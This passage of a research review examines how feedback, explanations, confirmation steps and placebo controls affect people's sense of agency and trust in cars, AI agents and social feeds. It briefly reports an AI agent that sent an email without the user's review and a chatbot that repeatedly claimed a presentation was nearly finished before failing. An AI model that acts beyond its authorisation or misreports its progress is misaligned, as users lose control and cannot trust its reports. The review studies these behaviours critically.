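Margondai and colleagues found no sign that losing some autonomy turned students against AI. At the end of the session, the two groups gave similar answers about their capability, confidence and responsibility when working with AI. Their ratings of their autonomy with AI in general were almost identical, at 3.38 with detailed reasoning and 3.37 without. None of these questions measured trust directly. However, Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment with 216 people in which Sullivan and Weger found that more transparency increased trust. Explanations may therefore raise trust in a system while slightly weakening people's sense that a decision is theirs, but a study would have to measure both in the same people to show this.

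*Examining Drivers' Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) combines the two measures. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions and hands control back to the driver when it can't continue. A simulator experiment with 33 participants examined how these handovers affected drivers' sense of agency and trust, how dangerous the situation seemed, and whether drivers agreed with the car's decision to hand over. Asking about agreement is especially useful because a handover returns actual control to the driver whether or not she wants it. She may feel more in control because she is steering again, but trust the car less because it handed over at a bad moment.

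In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, Avgousti (2025) studied cars designed to need no driver. Thirty-six people took three rides in virtual reality. One was a baseline ride, another gave them buttons to give the car information or intervene, and the third combined the buttons with explanations. Some people heard the explanations and others read them. The messages were either "how" messages, such as "The car is stopping", or "why" messages, such as "Obstacle ahead". These "why" messages name something on the road, so they are not quite the same as distal explanations, which give the car's goal.

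Spoken explanations produced somewhat more trust than written ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who liked the buttons trusted the car significantly more than people who did not, and Avgousti concludes that even minimal, optional controls can foster trust. This does not follow, because the finding compares people with different opinions of the same buttons. Someone who already trusts the car may like more of its features. People who said before the rides that they were comfortable with automation trusted the car more and pressed the buttons less.

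The rankings are better evidence that people want some control, because everyone compared the same three rides. Most found the ride with buttons and explanations the least uncomfortable, and people consistently preferred both rides with buttons to the baseline. But comfort is different from trust, and Avgousti did not measure the sense of agency directly.

The thesis also compared people's trust in the car with how often they pressed the buttons to intervene. The car could handle every situation by itself, so Avgousti regarded interventions as unnecessary, and people who trusted the car might be expected to intervene less. People with higher trust scores pressed the buttons slightly less often, whether they heard the explanations or read them, but neither correlation was statistically significant.

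## Touchless car controls: how immediate feedback affects control and trust

Some cars have gesture controls, which let the driver speed up the fan by holding up her hand in a pose that a camera recognises. She doesn't have to look for a button, but she also doesn't feel one move under her finger, so she needs another sign that the car has registered her command. This sign is much simpler than an explanation because it shows only that the car received her command, not why the system acts as it does.

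How immediate a response feels depends on how soon it comes, which sense it reaches, and how clearly it follows from the action. If people infer from timing whether they caused something, all three should affect how much in control they feel. When a response is late, something else could have caused it. The sense matters too, because a driver watching the road may be slow to notice an icon lighting up on a screen, and will then think it came late. In *Agency in mid-air interfaces*, Cornelio Martinez, De Pirro and colleagues (2017) found about as much binding with touchless controls as with physical ones, and more when the response was felt or heard than when it was seen.

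A response also has to fit the action. If a car makes the same beep for every purpose, the beep is weak evidence that a gesture worked. Evangelou, Georgiou and Moore (2024) found in *Mid-air haptic congruence with virtual objects modulates the implicit sense of agency* that binding weakened when the touch people felt did not match the movement of a virtual button, but their ratings of control did not change.

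### How long a response can take

There is no single delay at which people stop feeling in control. In their review, Limerick and colleagues report that binding breaks down beyond 650 milliseconds when people simply press a button, but was intact at 2,250 milliseconds in Berberian's aircraft experiment. The second figure is less certain because it rests on time estimates that varied with the level of automation.

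People seem to tolerate delay much less when it affects the sight of their own movement. In an earlier experiment that Evangelou and colleagues cite, ten people pressed a virtual button with an on-screen hand that lagged behind their real one by up to 150 milliseconds. The longer the lag, the less control they said they had over the hand. When ultrasound gave them the sensation of touching the button, this decline was no longer statistically significant. Binding did not change reliably with the lag, so measuring binding alone would have missed the loss of reported control.

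Expectation can partly make up for a missing response. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Moore and Haggard in which a key press was very likely to produce a tone. People showed binding even on the occasional trials when no tone followed. A driver whose gesture control has worked many times may feel that she has turned up the fan before she notices any air.

### Speaking, typing and tapping one's arm

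The delay users experience can also differ from the one engineers measure. Limerick, Moore and Coyle (2015), in *Empirical Evidence for a Diminished Sense of Agency in Speech Interfaces*, had 14 people either say "Go" or press Enter, and played a tone 500 milliseconds later. For speech, the computer timed the delay from the end of the word. But people judged that they had acted when they began to speak, about 300 milliseconds earlier, so for them the tone came after roughly 800 milliseconds.

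Binding averaged 45.9 milliseconds for speech and 45.6 for the key. Only the key's result was statistically significant, because the speech results varied far more from person to person. In a second experiment, the computer played the tone 300 milliseconds after the start of the word. Among the 13 people analysed, binding averaged 94 milliseconds for the key and −10 for speech.

Limerick, Moore and Coyle conclude that people feel less in control when they use their voice than when they press a key. They suggest that speaking competes with thinking for working memory, or that a spoken command produces fewer sensations than a key press. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence that voice reduces the feeling of control is weak. The averages for the two inputs were practically identical in the first experiment, and in the second even the key press did not produce statistically significant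 binding. The researchers also tested whether each input produced binding, which is different from testing whether one produced more than the other.

The evidence that touch strengthens binding is better. Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, compared tapping one's own forearm with pressing a button. Both actions produced a beep after 250 milliseconds. Binding averaged 109 milliseconds for the arm and 43 for the button, and 15 of the 18 people analysed showed more binding with the arm. This may be because people feel the tap twice, in the finger and in the arm. Bergström and colleagues also found more binding with the arm than with a key, but participants did not rate their control higher with the arm.

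### Touch or sound while driving

*Mid-Air Haptic Feedback Improves Implicit Agency and Trust* (Evangelou, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few experiments to measure both agency and trust in a driving simulator. Thirty people aged 19 to 40 sat in the shell of a car and drove two laps of a simulated circuit in each of three conditions. In two of the conditions, the experimenter asked them at each checkpoint to select either the fan, by holding up four fingers, or the seat temperature, by holding up three.

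In the touch condition, a device to the left of the steering wheel focused ultrasound on the driver's hand. The driver felt movement down the hand after selecting the fan and up the hand after selecting the seat. In the sound condition, the driver heard a high tone for the fan and a low tone for the seat. In both conditions, the feedback came 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds after the gesture, so the experiment compared touch with sound and did not test whether faster feedback is better. Participants believed the delay could be anything up to a second, and they estimated it aloud each time. In the third condition, they made no gestures and estimated the gap between two tones while driving.

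The estimates averaged 306 milliseconds with touch, 388 with sound and 380 for the two tones, compared with a true average of 400. By the usual reasoning, people had a feeling of agency when they felt the response and little or none when they heard it. This is hard to believe, because the gestures almost always worked in both conditions, and people's ratings of how much they controlled the gesture and how far it caused the response did not differ reliably.

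People may perceive a gap as shorter when it ends with a touch than when it ends with a tone, whether or not they caused the touch. Testing this would require a condition in which people feel the ultrasound without having made a gesture. Evangelou (2024) acknowledges the problem in a doctoral thesis, *Investigating the effects of mid-air haptics on the sense of agency*, but argues that earlier research makes this explanation unlikely. Evangelou suggests instead that when driving takes up most of a person's attention, a sensation on the hand that made the gesture becomes especially important evidence of who caused it. That would explain why sound did badly here but well in the 2017 experiments, where nobody was driving. Alternatively, the noise of the simulated car may have made the tones harder to hear.

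### More trust with the same recogniser

After the touch and sound conditions, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the gesture recognition system when selecting an icon. They trusted it more with touch feedback than with sound. If the type of feedback made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. However, Evangelou and colleagues also compared ratings of efficiency and innovativeness, and neither differed reliably. With the usual correction for three comparisons, that figure would have to be below 1.7% for the difference in trust to count as reliable. The published range for the size of the difference is 0 to 1.5 points, so touch may have increased trust considerably or hardly at all.

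If the increase in trust is real, it was not due to better gesture recognition, which was the same in both conditions. A driver who can clearly feel which icon she has selected is better able to notice an error, so she may still reasonably trust the system as a whole more. We can learn little about reliance from the experiment, because participants had to use the gestures whether they trusted them or not.

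Binding and trust both rose with touch, but this doesn't show that one raised the other. At the end of the session, after using the gesture system with both touch and sound, participants also completed a longer questionnaire about their trust in it. Their answers did not correlate significantly with either binding or ratings of control. With only 30 people, a correlation would have needed to exceed about 0.36 to be significant, so a moderate one could have gone undetected. The questionnaire also asked about the system in general, not about touch and sound separately. Evangelou and colleagues do not report a more informative comparison, which is whether the people whose binding increased most with touch were also those whose trust increased most.

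### Feedback that means something

In the simulator, drivers could tell which icon they had selected from the direction of movement on their hand. *Sense of agency in gesture-based interactions* (Evangelou, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters that feedback identifies the selected icon. The study analysed data from 35 people who made the same two gestures at a desk, without driving. The response was either a touch or an animation on a screen. In the first version, it moved up for both icons. In the second, it moved up for the seat and down for the fan. In the third, it traced an L for the seat, like the side view of a chair, and a circle for the fan.

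People judged the delay to be 33 milliseconds shorter with touch than with the animation. Their feeling that their gesture had caused the response was also slightly stronger with touch, by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale. Touch did not change how much control they felt over the gesture or how responsible they felt for which icon was selected. None of these measures differed reliably between the three versions.

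This is surprising, because in the first version the feedback felt the same whether the system had selected the fan or the seat. A person who asked for the fan could tell that the system had registered something, but not that it had understood her, and this seems to have been enough. The feedback's meaning might have mattered more if the system had often made mistakes, because people would have needed it to catch them. The researchers also warn that an experiment with six conditions may miss small effects.

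These participants completed the same trust questionnaire, and this time people who reported more agency also reported more trust, with a correlation of 0.64. The published range of uncertainty, 0.37 to 0.62, must be wrong because it excludes the reported correlation. The standard formula gives roughly 0.4 to 0.8. Binding again did not correlate with trust.

The paper describes higher trust as making people more likely to report agency, but a sense of agency could equally increase trust, or something else could affect both. The camera may have recognised some people's hands better than others', giving those people more actual control and good reason to trust the system. General attitudes may also have affected answers about both trust and agency, since people who were more anxious about computers reported less agency. In the thesis, Evangelou treats the link with caution because it did not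 appear in the simulator.

Evangelou and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which drivers gave spoken commands to a virtual or physical assistant. Drivers reported more control and trust when the virtual assistant was more humanlike, but less of both when the physical assistant was more humanlike. Cheng's group concluded that perceived control explains the link between humanlike design and trust. The evidence that feeling in control goes with trust therefore comes from people's own reports of both, while binding did not predict trust in either of Evangelou's experiments.

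Two of the researchers on both of Evangelou's experiments worked for Ultraleap, which makes the ultrasound device. This is no reason to dismiss the results, some of which were unfavourable to the product, but an independent team should repeat the trust comparison with more people.

### What a quick response leaves out

In all these experiments, the system had very little to decide beyond recognising a pose, a word or a tap, and the user knew what the right result was. Prompt feedback suits such a task because the user mainly needs to know whether the system registered her input.

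A recommender or an AI assistant has much more to decide than a touchless car control, and a quick response doesn't show how it decides or whether it decides well. If someone clicks "not interested" under a video and the video vanishes at once, she can be sure that the click registered, but not that the system understood what she disliked or will show her fewer videos like it. The same is true of a meter that moves as people type, and of an assistant that acknowledges a request at once but needs many more steps to carry it out.

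A faster response can reduce actual control. Limerick and colleagues point out that speech and gesture recognisers can be more accurate if they have more time to classify what the user did, but this slows their response. Suppose one version of a gesture control responds in 100 milliseconds and misreads one gesture in ten, while another takes 600 milliseconds and misreads one in a hundred. A driver trying each for a minute might well feel more in control with the first, although the second would do what she wanted more often.

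## Instructing a computer or an AI assistant that acts on one's behalf

Someone who asks an assistant to arrange a business trip knows less about what will happen next than a driver who signals for more air from the fan, because the assistant takes several steps of its own between the instruction and the result. Psychologists first studied this arrangement with people. *Action and perception in social contexts* (Pfister, Obhi and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which a leader pressed a button and a follower responded by pressing a second button, which produced a tone. Leaders showed binding for the follower's press but not for the tone. They may have discounted the tone because they knew the follower had caused it, or the tone may have come too long after their own press.

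In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) replaced the follower with a computer. They ran two online experiments to test whether people feel agency over the computer's first response to an instruction, and whether they feel it over the eventual result.

### From the key press to the result

The analysis of the first experiment included 35 people. Each trial began when the participant pressed a key. A beep followed after 200 to 700 milliseconds. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved that way. In the "specific" condition, participants pressed an arrow key and the voice named that arrow's direction. In the "general" condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose a direction at random. After each trial, participants estimated the length of one of the three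 gaps between these events.

People judged the gap between their key press and the beep as short, the gap between the beep and the voice as longer, and the gap between the voice and the movement as longest. The kind of key they pressed made no difference. Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the beep but not over the movement, much as Pfister's leaders felt none over the final tone. They also saw weaknesses in their design, since the beep came between the instruction and the computer's response, and nobody had any reason to care where the square went.

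The second experiment, which included 47 people in its analysis, removed the beep and turned the task into a game. A ghost-like character moved left or right and either collected or lost ten points. Participants again pressed an arrow key, which the voice matched, or the space bar, which made the computer pick left or right at random. They estimated the time between the key press and the voice or between the voice and the movement. After 18 trials, they rated from 0 to 4 how strongly they felt they had caused the character's movement in the last round.

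The average error was −41.9 milliseconds for the first gap, which Didion and colleagues interpret as binding. For the second gap it was +30.6 milliseconds, not significantly different from zero, so they infer that people had no immediate feeling of agency over the result. Again, choosing the direction made no reliable difference to the time estimates, but it made a large difference to the ratings. People who had chosen the direction mostly said they had caused the movement, and people who had pressed the space bar mostly said they had not.

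Participants' low ratings after pressing the space bar correctly reflected their lack of control over the outcome. They decided when the character moved, but a random choice decided where it went and whether they won or lost points. Their considered judgement therefore followed their actual control, while their time estimates were the same whether the computer followed their instructions or chose at random. Their ratings were low even when the random choice won them points, so they didn't take credit for lucky moves. Unlike Langer's lottery players, they were given nothing to choose, which probably explains why they had no illusion of control.

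### What the time estimates leave open

The evidence that people felt no agency over the result is weaker than the evidence from the ratings. People tend to underestimate long intervals more than short ones. To correct for this, Didion and colleagues predicted each error from the true length of the interval and analysed only what was left over, the residual. In an ordinary regression, residuals average zero across all trials, so if they are negative for one gap, they have to be positive for another.

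Suppose the two gaps were equally long, and people judged the first as 150 milliseconds too short and the second as 80 milliseconds too short. Subtracting the average error of −115 would leave residuals of −35 and +35. The second gap would then appear to show no binding, even though people had judged it 80 milliseconds too short. The published figures of −41.9 and +30.6 fit this pattern. From them we can conclude that people judged the first gap as about 73 milliseconds shorter than the second, allowing for length, but not that binding was absent from the second. According to the paper, the uncorrected errors in the first experiment followed a similar pattern. That supports the difference between the gaps, but there was still no comparison condition in which nobody gave an instruction.

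Participants also never estimated the time between their own key press and the character's movement. The second gap was between two machine events, the first of which was a spoken word that people may time from its start or its end. A person could perceive that gap accurately and still feel that their key press had moved the character.

Even with better measurements, binding might not reveal whether people felt the choice was theirs. In *Forced Yet Free*, Toida (2026) separates the question "Did my action produce this effect?" from "Did this choice originate from me?" and argues that binding mainly concerns the first. Pressing the space bar did make the computer speak, so people could show binding even for a word they had not chosen. Earlier results on choice are mixed. Toida cites an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which choosing an action changed ratings of agency but not binding,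 and another by Barlas and Obhi in which having more options strengthened binding.

The aircraft experiment is harder to reconcile with the game. Berberian and colleagues found that both binding and ratings fell as soon as the computer chose the heading. Binding may work differently when the partner is a machine. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that binding reflected the sense of agency when two people acted together, but not when a person acted with a computer.

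People's considered judgements are not always as accurate as they were in the game. Toida describes "forcing", in which a magician steers a spectator towards a particular card while the spectator feels the choice was free. The players in the game could easily see that they had only one key to press. An assistant that lists one flight above three others also influences the choice, but much less obviously, and the traveller may be sure she decided for herself.

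Didion and colleagues recommend that designers add some friction, so that people stop to consider their responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions. Their experiments did not test this recommendation, and the players judged their control accurately without added friction. The experiments also did not measure trust, and the researchers acknowledge that moving a character left or right is far simpler than most of what people ask of an assistant.

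### Asking before acting

Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing automation and control*, tested whether a request for confirmation, an obvious form of friction, changes how employees see an AI assistant. Participants in Germany role-played filing a request for a business trip through a chatbot. One version filed the request as soon as it had enough information, while the other first listed the details and waited for approval. The paper's summary gives 451 participants, but the results cover 462.

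Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness, transparency, ease of use and usefulness. They also rated their own autonomy, using statements such as "I could control how the tasks were done". None of the five ratings differed significantly between the two versions (corrected for multiple tests, p = 1.00 for trust and autonomy and p = 0.21 for transparency).

Testing all five ratings together did reveal a very small difference (Pillai's trace 0.024, p = .047). The version people used accounted for about 2.4% of the variation in the weighted mix of ratings that best separated the two groups. A second analysis that added age and gender explained only 3.5% of the variation in total. Hennekeuser and colleagues argue that the choice between the two versions still shapes the experience as a whole, which is a generous reading of a result that only just reached significance. With about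 230 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of a third of a standard deviation in any one rating, so any effect of confirmation on trust or autonomy in this task is small.

This may be because the trip was fictional, so participants had nothing to lose by trusting the chatbot, and because the confirmation only repeated details they had just supplied. Even so, within each group, every pair of the five ratings had a correlation of at least 0.46, so people who felt more autonomy also tended to trust the chatbot more. However, people who liked the chatbot may simply have rated it higher on everything.

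Being asked to confirm seems to matter much more to people when an assistant takes an action they can't undo. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports a study in which 20 computer science students did five tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can work with files and send messages. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. Students rated their trust at 3.10 out of 5 for this task and at 3.80 to 3.95 for the others. They rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 for this task and at 2.85 or less for the others.

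Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". They argue that the students were unhappy because the agent had acted without authorisation, not because it had done the job badly. All 20 students mentioned the missing confirmation step. One acknowledged telling the agent to send the email, but still thought it should have paused for a person to review the text. That student had used actual control over whether the email was sent, but wanted a second chance to decide.

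Quality may still have played a part, because students also rated the email task the least successful, at 3.70 compared with 4.30 or more for the others. Only one task involved sending anything, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an irreversible action from that of writing to a professor. It does show that a task's importance is not enough to make people want confirmation. Students trusted the agent about as much with the highest-stakes task, checking which version of an assignment to submit, as they did with easier ones. In that task the agent only gave advice, and the student could check the file before handing it in.

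### Whether checking gives people more control

Confirmation gives people actual control only if they notice what is wrong. Errors also accumulate in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 87.5% of the time will complete eight steps without an error only about 34% of the time (0.875⁸). If the user checks only at the end, she has to search through every step to find the first mistake, and the agent has to redo everything after it.

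*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports a method for deciding when an agent should pause for the user to check its work. The method weighs the time people spend on each check against the time they would otherwise spend finding and fixing errors. Forty-eight people tried the schedule on simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game. They finished 13.5% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. These checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

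The agent made a mistake in every trial that compared the two schedules. Extra checks would save less time with an agent that made fewer mistakes, and would add time whenever it made none. The preference for extra checks also does not directly measure control or trust, although one participant compared the agent to a new employee whose work she would inspect until he had proved himself. On that view, people want checks because they do not yet trust the agent, and would want fewer as their trust grew.

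Giving people more say over what an AI agent does will not necessarily change their trust in it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people worked with an AI agent that planned and carried out everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent as it carried out each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups, but taking part in the planning made the work more mentally demanding and more frustrating.

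Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce the correct outcome. Their answers counted as calibrated if they trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. For the three tasks in which the agent's original plan was flawed, only 3% to 27% of each group gave calibrated answers, so most people trusted flawed plans. Being allowed to edit the plan did not help them tell good plans from bad ones.

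Editing also had mixed effects on the plans themselves. It improved one of the flawed plans, for the currency exchange. Nobody got a correct result on that task without editing, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit the plan did. Participants had a great deal of actual control, but some made perfect plans worse, and the average quality of those plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale.

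### Being told but unable to intervene

An agent that works in a web browser can read whatever is on the page, including names, addresses and bank details. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an add-on that finds and hides this information from the agent. For the most sensitive kinds, it pauses the agent until the user allows or denies access. Fourteen people compared the full add-on with a version that only notified them about private information, and with one that neither notified them nor hid anything.

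People found notification without control significantly more frustrating than the full add-on. One participant complained of being warned about an operation involving private data with no way to stop it, and said, "It's almost better not to tell me anything at all." Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowing what an agent does without being able to intervene is worse than not knowing. The interviews support this conclusion, but the frustration ratings do not show that notification alone was worse than no notification, because the only significant difference they report is between notification alone and the full add-on.

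The complaint is still informative, because announcements made supervisors in Le Goff's aircraft experiments more willing to accept the system. The difference is probably in what people learned from the announcements. A supervisor wants the aircraft to avoid a collision, and an arrow showing the turn lets her see that the system is doing what she wants. Someone notified that an agent is about to read her bank details learns of something she may want to prevent, and sees that she can't.

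Trust differed significantly between the three versions (p = .030), while the difference in perceived control fell just short of significance (p = .06). Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far participants agreed in ranking the versions, was 0.25 for trust, and the same formula gives about 0.21 for perceived control. With only 14 participants, that gap means very little, so these results don't show that the add-on affected trust but not felt control. In the interviews, several participants connected control with trust. One said that having the controls definitely increased trust in the agent and gave a feeling of safety.

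Some of that safety was illusory. In a separate technical test on 2,189 pieces of sensitive information, the add-on's model identified them with an average accuracy of about 75%. Users could click on anything it missed to hide it, but they seldom did, partly because doing so would have required constant attention. A person who has denied the agent access to her bank details may therefore feel in control of her private information while the agent reads something else that the add-on missed.

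### Feeling more capable with a system one doesn't trust

All these experiments asked people about a task they had just done. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines everyday chatbot use instead. The researchers, most of whom worked for Google or the research firm Gemic, followed 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants recorded short videos about their experiences with AI and gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work.

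The most common experience participants described was a stronger sense of agency. Beacock and colleagues use "agency" to mean people's ability to act on the world around them, and expressly distinguish it from the feeling of controlling a particular action and its consequences. One father in Singapore, for example, had used AI to learn about autism services for his son. He felt able to judge whether the clinicians knew what they were doing, and no longer felt that things were out of his control. He was describing control over his life, not over the chatbot. Similarly, someone can feel more in control of her career because a chatbot writes good emails for her, even if she has no idea why it chose the words it did.

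These gains seemed to matter more to people than errors. A business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting it failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with more important things, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student also carried on after receiving a made-up figure in some investment advice. He said his trust couldn't be broken because he "never had it in the first place."

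Beacock and colleagues argue that traditional models of trust can no longer explain how people use AI. They say users ask whether the chatbot makes them feel more capable and weigh that against the possible consequences of an error, rather than judging whether it is reliable. This plausibly explains why people keep using something they know to be unreliable. But it challenges the older research less than they suggest, because Lee and See's account already allows for people who, like the medical student, rely on a system they do not trust.

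The feeling of being more capable may also be wrong. Several participants worried that they were losing skills, and one had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. The researchers did not test whether anyone had become more capable, and they acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory. The sample probably also understates the importance of errors, because the researchers recruited people who already used a chatbot every day. Anyone who had given up after a serious mistake was unlikely to be among them.

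## Social media feeds: hidden sorting and sliders that do nothing

Unlike people who instruct an AI assistant, many Facebook users have not known that a machine is acting for them. An algorithm chooses what to show in the News Feed, the list of posts on the site's home page, and leaves out some of what a user's friends post. In *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, and found that 25 (62.5%) did not know that the feed hid anything.

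### Blaming oneself or one's friends

The researchers asked each person to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted something for all her friends to see, then asked whether the post would appear in that person's feed. The unaware users said it would. They thought that if they missed it, it would be because they had scrolled too quickly or visited Facebook too rarely, and that they could always go back and find it.

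Some participants had also assumed that friends whose posts never appeared had stopped posting, had left Facebook, or did not feel close enough to share things with them. The paper's title quotes a participant who had assumed the last of these about a friend.

When users blame themselves for missing a post, it implies that they overestimate their control. Someone who thinks she missed Sarah's post because she didn't scroll far enough believes that her scrolling determines what she sees, but the algorithm may have removed the post before she opened the page. Eslami and colleagues did not ask people at this stage how much in control they felt, so we can't say whether the unaware users felt more in control than the others.

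The 15 people who knew about the sorting were mostly active Facebook users. They opened it about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 times for the rest, and all of them had used at least one setting to adjust their feed. Years of membership made no noticeable difference. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people have to engage actively with a feed to discover the algorithm on their own. Knowing that a feed is sorted may also lead people to look for its settings.

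### Seeing what the feed left out

The researchers then showed everyone FeedVis, an application they had built to reveal the hidden posts. One column listed everything a user's friends had posted over a week or less, and a second listed only the posts Facebook had included in the feed. Another view grouped friends by how often their posts appeared in the feed. The length of the first column shocked many people, and some were angry, especially when the missing posts came from family or close friends.

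FeedVis also let people rearrange the results, and they disagreed with the algorithm much more about friends than about posts. On average, they moved 43% of their friends to a different group, but wanted to change only 17% of the 20 individual posts they looked at, half of which the algorithm had shown and half hidden. More than half of the participants came to appreciate the sorting during the session, often because the hidden posts were birthday messages and other exchanges that did not concern them.

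Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered a follow-up email. Twenty-four said they were at least as satisfied with the News Feed as before. The other six were less satisfied, and some said they no longer trusted it to show them what they wanted to know. Twenty-one people had started trying to influence what they saw. Some switched the feed to "Most Recent", which gave them more actual control over the order of posts. Others changed which posts they "liked", hoping the algorithm would adjust, but they had no good way to check whether it did.

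Eslami and colleagues report that learning about the algorithm also strengthened people's overall feelings of control. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The email's questions covered satisfaction and changes in how people used Facebook, but not control, so the finding rests on what people chose to mention. One person felt "less empowered" because Facebook could change the rules at any time. The study also had no comparison group of users who had not seen FeedVis.

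### A slider that shuffles the feed

Someone who learns that a feed is sorted will probably look for a way to change the sorting. Social media companies offer settings such as "Not interested in this post" but rarely document exactly what these settings do, and users have few ways to find out. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked whether people would be happier with a feed that had a control even if it did not work.

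Researchers built an experimental Twitter feed with a slider labelled "Popularity". In one version, the slider filtered posts by how popular they were. In the other, it was a placebo control, a setting that appears to work but doesn't do what it says, and the feed showed posts at random. The researchers ran one study with interviews and another online. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had a slider, whether or not the slider worked. The placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale compared with having no slider.

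When the posts were not what they expected, people also often blamed themselves instead of the slider, and they did this with the random slider as well as the real one. For example, someone who moves the slider to "popular" and sees a post with three likes may decide that she misunderstood what "popular" meant, or that the post must be popular with some group she doesn't know. Facebook users who blamed their own scrolling when they missed posts reasoned in much the same way. People who treat each failure as their own mistake are unlikely to discover that a control is a placebo.

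This looks like a modern case of Langer's illusion of control, though giving people a choice may not be enough to produce that illusion. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which choosing rarely made people think they were more likely to get a good outcome. The main result of the slider experiment also concerns satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with a feed without feeling any control over it.

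The effect did not seem to carry over to real feeds. Vaccaro and colleagues studied how people controlled their own social media and found that using the existing settings had little impact on satisfaction. People improvised instead, for example by scrolling quickly past what they didn't want. Vaccaro's doctoral dissertation, *Configuration and control in social media systems* (2020), also examined another kind of control, the right to appeal when a platform removes a post. Appeals did not make people see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy.

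### Four ways a placebo could work

*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, by Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), reports a larger test by a group that included Vaccaro and two other members of the original team. The researchers considered four mechanisms that might explain why a random slider would please users.

People may expect a popularity slider to improve the feed, and this expectation may affect what they notice after using it. They may have learned to associate clicking on things with satisfaction, whatever the click does. They may value sovereignty, meaning having a control available even if they don't use it. Or they may enjoy a shuffled feed because it shows more varied and surprising posts, in which case the slider would be improving the feed and the effect would not be a placebo effect.

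Each mechanism predicts a different pattern of answers:

| Mechanism | Who should feel more in control | Who should be more satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | People who use a slider, working or not | The same people, because they feel in control |
| Clicking | Nobody | People who click any setting, however trivial |
| Sovereignty | People who have a setting, even if they don't use it | The same people, because they feel in control |
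| Randomness | Nobody | People who see a shuffled feed |

The participants came from a probability sample of American adults, which a survey organisation had recruited from a national list of home addresses. This makes them more representative than the usual volunteers, although only 14.5% of those invited completed the survey and the researchers discarded many careless responses. The main analysis covered 762 people, who each chose topics such as sports or news and browsed a feed of tweets for 60 seconds.

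They were randomly assigned to a feed. Two groups of 66 people had no setting; one saw the newest tweets first, and the other saw the tweets in random order. Another 254 people had a working popularity slider, and 226 had a placebo slider. The remaining 150 had a button labelled "Swap first two threads", which did only that. It gave people something to click without making the feed noticeably better.

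Both sliders had seven positions and stayed off until the participant switched them on. The working slider divided the feed into sevenths by number of likes, and each position showed one of them. The placebo slider divided the feed at random. Moving it still brought up different tweets immediately, so a participant who felt that she had changed the feed was mistaken only about how.

### A much smaller effect on satisfaction

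Participants rated how much they agreed that they had enjoyed the feed and that they were satisfied with what it showed them in the end. Average satisfaction was similar in all five groups. The largest gap, between people with the working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no setting, was 0.13 points when converted to a seven-point scale. Hsu and colleagues estimated a 96% probability that this gap was below 0.45 points. The original placebo slider had produced a gap of about one point.

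The results did not support three of the mechanisms. People with the shuffled feed were no happier than people who saw the newest tweets first, and clicking the swap button did not noticeably raise satisfaction. People who had a slider but ignored it were no more satisfied than people who had none.

Because the slider did nothing, expectations were the remaining explanation for any effect. People who used it were slightly more satisfied, and in the statistical model, feeling more in control accounted for this. Only about 30% of those who had a slider used it, which helps explain why the group averages barely changed.

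### Feeling in control of a shuffled feed

Hsu and colleagues measured feelings of control separately, again with two statements. One said that the participant had felt in control. The other attributed the feed to forces beyond the participant's control, so the researchers reversed its score. Few people scored high, even among those who used the placebo slider. The researchers estimated from their model that using it raised the chance of a high score from 8% to 12%.

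Using the working slider multiplied the odds of a high score by about 1.3, compared with 1.5 for the placebo. The plausible range for each estimate just includes no effect, and the estimates are too uncertain to show that the placebo did better. Still, they suggest that people's feeling of control depended little on whether the slider worked.

The restriction to people who used the slider calls for some caution, because the researchers assigned sliders at random but participants chose whether to use them. People who try a new control may be more inclined to say they feel in control in general. The researchers adjusted for this with three questions about how far people see themselves as responsible for what happens to them, but such an adjustment is never complete.

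People with higher control scores were much more likely to be highly satisfied, but this link has a similar weakness. They answered both sets of questions after browsing, and someone who had enjoyed the tweets may have agreed more readily with everything.

The researchers also chose not to measure anyone's expectations, because asking people what they expect from a product can itself change how they experience it. The results fit the expectations mechanism better than the rival explanations, but they would also fit a simpler account in which people feel more in control after moving something and seeing the page change. The swap button was meant to test for this, but it moved only two threads, and a change that small may not have felt like control over the feed.

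### Twitter users with their own feeds

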